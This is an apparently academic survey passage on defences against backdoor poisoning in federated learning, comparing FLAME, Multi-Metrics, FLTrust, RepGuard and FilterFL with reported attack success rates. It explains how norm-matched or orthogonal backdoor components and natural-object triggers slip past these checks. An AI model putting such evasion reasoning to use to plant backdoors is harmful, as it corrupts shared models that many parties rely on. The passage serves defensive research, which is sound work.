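According to *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a server using FLAME clips every update to the median norm, then groups the updates by the cosine similarity between each pair. It averages only the updates in a cluster that contains more than half of the clients. FLAME also adds random noise to the model to weaken any backdoor that gets through. Clipping doesn't change an update's direction, so the server would find the same clusters if it clipped afterwards.

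Comparing the directions of updates exposes a norm-matched backdoor if it pulls the update in an unusual direction, but this assumes that most honest updates point in similar directions, which often isn't true. In the earlier ten-client example, any two honest updates had a cosine of −1/7, while a malicious and an honest one had a cosine of 0. The malicious updates were therefore slightly closer in direction to the honest ones than the honest ones were to each other, and the honest updates didn't form a cluster.

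This may explain why FLAME's ASR in the table jumps from 10.9% to 87.2% with even mild heterogeneity. Later results vary widely:

- In *FedBAP* (2025), three different backdoors reached success rates between 99.5% and 100% under FLAME.
- *BackDFL* (2026) tests networks in which clients exchange models without a central server. FLAME's average ASR over all attacks and datasets was 34.1%, which made it one of the two most consistent defences. On evenly divided traffic-sign data it held one attack with an optimised trigger below 10%, but on uneven data it failed against the same attack.
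- In *Beyond Corner Patches*, SABLE's ASR for hair colour with ResNet-18 was 59.8% under FLAME, compared with 81.3% under the plain mean.

An undisguised backdoor did equally well in that last test, at 59.3%, so staying close to the current model did not help SABLE against FLAME. On traffic signs, FLAME stopped neither the undisguised backdoor, which reached 98.8%, nor SABLE, which reached 99.4%.

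### Combining several distances

Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning* that any single measure catches only certain attacks. Their server computes three numbers for each client: the L2 norm of its update, the update's *Manhattan* norm (the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates), and the cosine between the client's model and the model it started from.

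The Manhattan norm can show how an update's length is spread across its parameters. In the earlier million-parameter example, an honest update, a concentrated deviation and an evenly spread one all had an L2 norm of 1,000s, but their Manhattan norms are about 860,000s, 10,000s and 1,000,000s, respectively.

For each of the three numbers, the server adds up a client's differences from all the other clients. It then combines the three totals, accounting for how they normally vary together. Suppose two totals each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. A client with a total of 2 on both gets a combined score of about 2.1, while a client with 2 on one and 0 on the other gets about 4.6. The second client scores higher because its combination of totals is rarer, even though neither total is larger than the first client's. The server discards the clients with the highest scores.

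Huang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 against an edge-case attack that keeps its updates within a norm limit:

| Measures used | Backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (plain mean) | 55.1% |
| L2 norm | 54.1% |
| Manhattan norm | 64.8% |
| Cosine | 66.8% |
| Manhattan norm and cosine | 6.6% |
| All three | 3.1% |

Each measure was useless alone, but together they almost stopped the backdoor, and clean accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points. Backdoor accuracy was 62.2% when the server only rescaled the three totals and did not account for their correlations.

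Their theoretical case for the Manhattan norm is weaker. They point out that in high dimensions, the gap between the largest and smallest norms grows faster for the Manhattan norm than for the L2 norm. But the Manhattan norms themselves also grow faster, by the same factor, so the relative gap shrinks equally quickly for both. The experiment supports using the two measures together, not replacing one with the other.

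In the same study, when attackers scaled their updates up on CIFAR-10, backdoor accuracy was 25.6% under the geometric median (RFA) and 64.8% under the plain mean. When they kept their updates within a norm limit, it was 52.6% under RFA and 14.4% under the mean. On handwritten digits, however, RFA did better than the mean against the norm-limited attack, with backdoor accuracy of 4% compared with 10%.

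FLAME also did well in these tests. It held the edge-case backdoor to an ASR of 5.1%, though clean accuracy fell by almost six points, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the added noise. Yang, Hu and colleagues used the same dataset and the same α (0.5) but found an ASR of 93.8% against FLAME. The two groups used different attacks, and the choice of attack affects the ASR at least as much as the choice of defence.

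Multi-metric detection still requires an honest majority. Huang and colleagues developed the Multi-Metrics detector, the most resistant single defence in experiments by Fenaux and colleagues, but they report that every defence they tested failed when attackers controlled half the clients.

### Comparison with trusted data

A server with its own small, clean dataset can evaluate updates without assuming that most clients are honest. In FLTrust, the server trains on this data and weights each client's update by its cosine similarity to the server's update. An update with an ordinary norm therefore gets little weight if its direction is very different from that of the server's update.

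Comparing each update's direction with the server's own update can miss a backdoor, because a backdoor doesn't have to oppose ordinary learning. Suppose an honest update has a cosine of 0.30 with the server's update, and a malicious client adds a backdoor component half as long as the honest update and at right angles to both updates. The cosine falls only to 0.30/√1.25, or 0.27. Honest clients with unusual data could easily score lower. Huang and colleagues add that the server's trusted data probably contain no edge cases, so those data can't reveal a backdoor that affects only edge cases.

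Recent results depend heavily on the attack. *FedBAP* reports that a fixed-pattern backdoor reached an attack success rate of at most 17.4% under FLTrust, while A3FL, which optimises its trigger, reached 98.5%.

Tusar and Sazid (2026), in *When Does Trust Help?*, suspected that flawed experiments had made such defences look better than they are. Some earlier researchers had used test data to standardise the inputs, taken the trusted dataset from the clients' own data, given the defence the attacker's exact trigger, or run each experiment only once. Tusar and Sazid removed these advantages and ran every test six times.

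The researchers studied systems that detect attacks on computer networks, usually with two malicious clients out of ten. The trigger was a fixed amount added to several input features. They tested FLTrust and their own method, RepGuard, which compares how each client's model and a trusted model represent and classify clean data.

The size of the trigger mattered most. At a size of 0.5, the ASR was 40% with no defence, 23% with FLTrust and 10% with RepGuard. At 2 or more, it was close to 100% in all three cases. This agrees with the simple classifier discussed earlier, where a larger trigger required a smaller change in weight. A large trigger therefore leaves less evidence in the update, although it may be easier to notice in the input.

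With a trigger of 1, they also varied heterogeneity:

| | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 | α = 1 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 100% | 92% | 98% | 98% |
| FLTrust | 86% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| RepGuard | 48% | 64% | 58% | 94% |

RepGuard did best on the most uneven data, where rules that compare clients with each other usually do worst. Its trusted reference could explain this, but Tusar and Sazid warn that the results varied a lot between runs. At α = 0.1, RepGuard's ASR was 36% after three runs and 48% after six.

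The defences were more useful against attackers who tried to ruin the model. With a trigger of size 5, macro-F1 was 0.30 under the plain mean, 0.63 with FLTrust and 0.68 with RepGuard, but the ASR was at least 93% in every case. On another dataset, FLTrust and RepGuard did reduce the ASR of an equally large trigger from 99.9% to below 60%.

When Tusar and Sazid let RepGuard test each client's model on the attacker's actual trigger, the attack success rate fell from 49% to 12%. They conclude that many of the near-zero rates in earlier work came from knowing the trigger rather than from the comparison with trusted data.

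### Inspecting what the model has learned

A real server doesn't know the trigger, but it can try to reconstruct it. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *FilterFL*, published the final version of the trigger-generation method in the earlier table. It has three stages:

1. The server averages all the updates into a trial model. It then generates, for each class, an image that the trial model classifies confidently but the previous model finds ambiguous. These images show what the model has just learned.
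2. It searches for patterns that switch *other* images to a class when added to them, as a trigger would.
3. It runs every client's model on these patterns and excludes any that responds with high confidence.

The method doesn't use the update's norm or direction. A backdoor has to respond to its trigger, so an attacker can't hide that response just by adjusting the update.

The attacker can still try to hide the trigger from the server. The method assumes that the previous model is clean and that models learn triggers faster than ordinary features. A backdoor that develops slowly over many rounds would weaken both assumptions. Triggers like DPOT's, which already tend to make the current model misclassify inputs, might also escape, because the first stage detects only what is new. If the trigger is a natural object, the server may struggle to tell it from something the model should learn.

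*Beyond Corner Patches* tests the last possibility. With ResNet-18 classifying hair colour and a pair of sunglasses as the trigger, SABLE's ASR under FilterFL was 87.8%, no lower than under the plain mean. The undisguised backdoor's ASR was 62.1%. With VGG-16, the figures were 78.1% and 57.6%. Much of the attack's success therefore came from the trigger itself. In the 2023 tests, which used artificial patterns, the ASR was below 8% at every level of heterogeneity, and below 1% on handwritten digits even with 80% of clients malicious.

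### Do more tests leave less room for a backdoor?

Defenders argue that an attacker who must look ordinary in many ways at once will have to weaken the backdoor. Ozdayi and colleagues predicted that an attacker could bring its training objective closer to that of honest clients, but that the attack would then probably become less effective. Huang and colleagues' results support this, since three measures that failed separately succeeded together.

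Critics reply that once a test is published, attackers know what their updates must satisfy. Yang, Li and colleagues argue that an attacker only has to get past the clipping and filtering to defeat defences like FLAME, and they report doing so against several. Neves (2025), in *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning*, reports an attack that evaded ten defences based on different kinds of evidence, with backdoor accuracy above 90%.

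In the earlier formula, k tests turn the attacker's problem into

minimise the backdoor loss of u, subject to s₁(u) ≤ τ₁, …, sₖ(u) ≤ τₖ.

Adding a test, like tightening a limit, can't make the attacker's task easier, but it may not make it noticeably harder. An update with a million coordinates could match honest values exactly on ten smooth statistics and still vary in about 999,990 independent directions. If the model can learn the backdoor in those directions, the attacker can still plant it while passing the tests.

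Whether the tests measure something the backdoor needs therefore matters more than how many tests there are. The norm, the Manhattan norm and the cosine only describe the update, but a backdoor can't work without responding to its trigger. This would explain why testing on the actual trigger worked so well for Tusar and Sazid, and why reconstructing the trigger is promising when the server can do it.

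Another attacker in the same study trained the backdoor while keeping the model's response to clean data close to that of the current shared model. This gained nothing against RepGuard, where the ASR was 38.7%, compared with 39.8% for the standard attack. The imitation may have had little effect on the attack. Tusar and Sazid instead take the result as evidence that imitation conflicts with planting the backdoor, but then the ASR should have fallen as the attacker imitated more strongly. It stayed between 39% and 44% as the strength rose fortyfold. The standard deviations were also around 20 percentage points, large enough to hide a real difference.

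More tests can at least slow an attacker down. Neves found that the backdoor could get past every defence if the attack continued for enough rounds. In some settings, the attacker needed to control only 0.1% of clients. Dao and colleagues report that recent defences have hidden weaknesses when clients take part at realistic rates or the attacker adapts the trigger. They also report that older methods are sometimes enough.

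### What strict tests cost honest clients

Since most clients are honest, even an accurate test may reject more honest updates than malicious ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 clients are malicious, and a test rejects 90% of malicious updates and 5% of honest ones. It rejects 9 malicious updates and about 50 honest ones, so about 85% of the rejected updates are honest.

Honest clients with unusual data are the most likely to be wrongly rejected, as in the oilfield study, and their data may be the hardest to replace. Tusar and Sazid worked from a published description to rebuild P4P, another defence, which combines a norm filter with several other tests. In their setting, the model was no more accurate with P4P than with plain averaging. They suspect that their version excluded honest clients with unusual data, and they don't blame the original method.

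Inspecting the model's behaviour has the same problem, because honest clients also teach the model new things. When Yang, Hu and colleagues left out the second stage of their method, FilterFL, the server mistook ordinary new features for triggers. Clean accuracy on evenly divided traffic-sign data fell from 96.4% to 85.5%, which they attribute to the exclusion of honest models. The full method avoided this in their tests, but in *Beyond Corner Patches*, accuracy on traffic signs without any attack was 78.9% under FilterFL and 96.8% under the plain mean.

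### Which tests can run on encrypted updates?

Most of these defences need access to individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. FLAME, for example, compares the direction of every pair of updates. FilterFL could still run its first two stages, which use only the previous model and the combined one, but not its third. The server might therefore detect a backdoor in a round without being able to tell which client planted it. It could discard the whole round, but then a single attacker could stop training by taking part repeatedly.

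Sign voting fits secure aggregation best because it needs only the sum of the votes and the sum of the updates. A malicious client could submit a vote of 100, so each client would have to prove that its votes were valid, much as clients in RoFL prove that their norms are under the limit. FLTrust could also work if the server published its own update and clients proved the cosine similarity of their updates to it, but publishing that update would also show attackers which direction to imitate.

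In *Fend for Yourself!*, Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2026) see a basic conflict between privacy-preserving technology and defences that rely on a trusted server. In their system for training models on graph data, each honest client cleans the shared model after downloading it, instead of the server looking for malicious updates. The client uses what it learned in earlier rounds as a reference.
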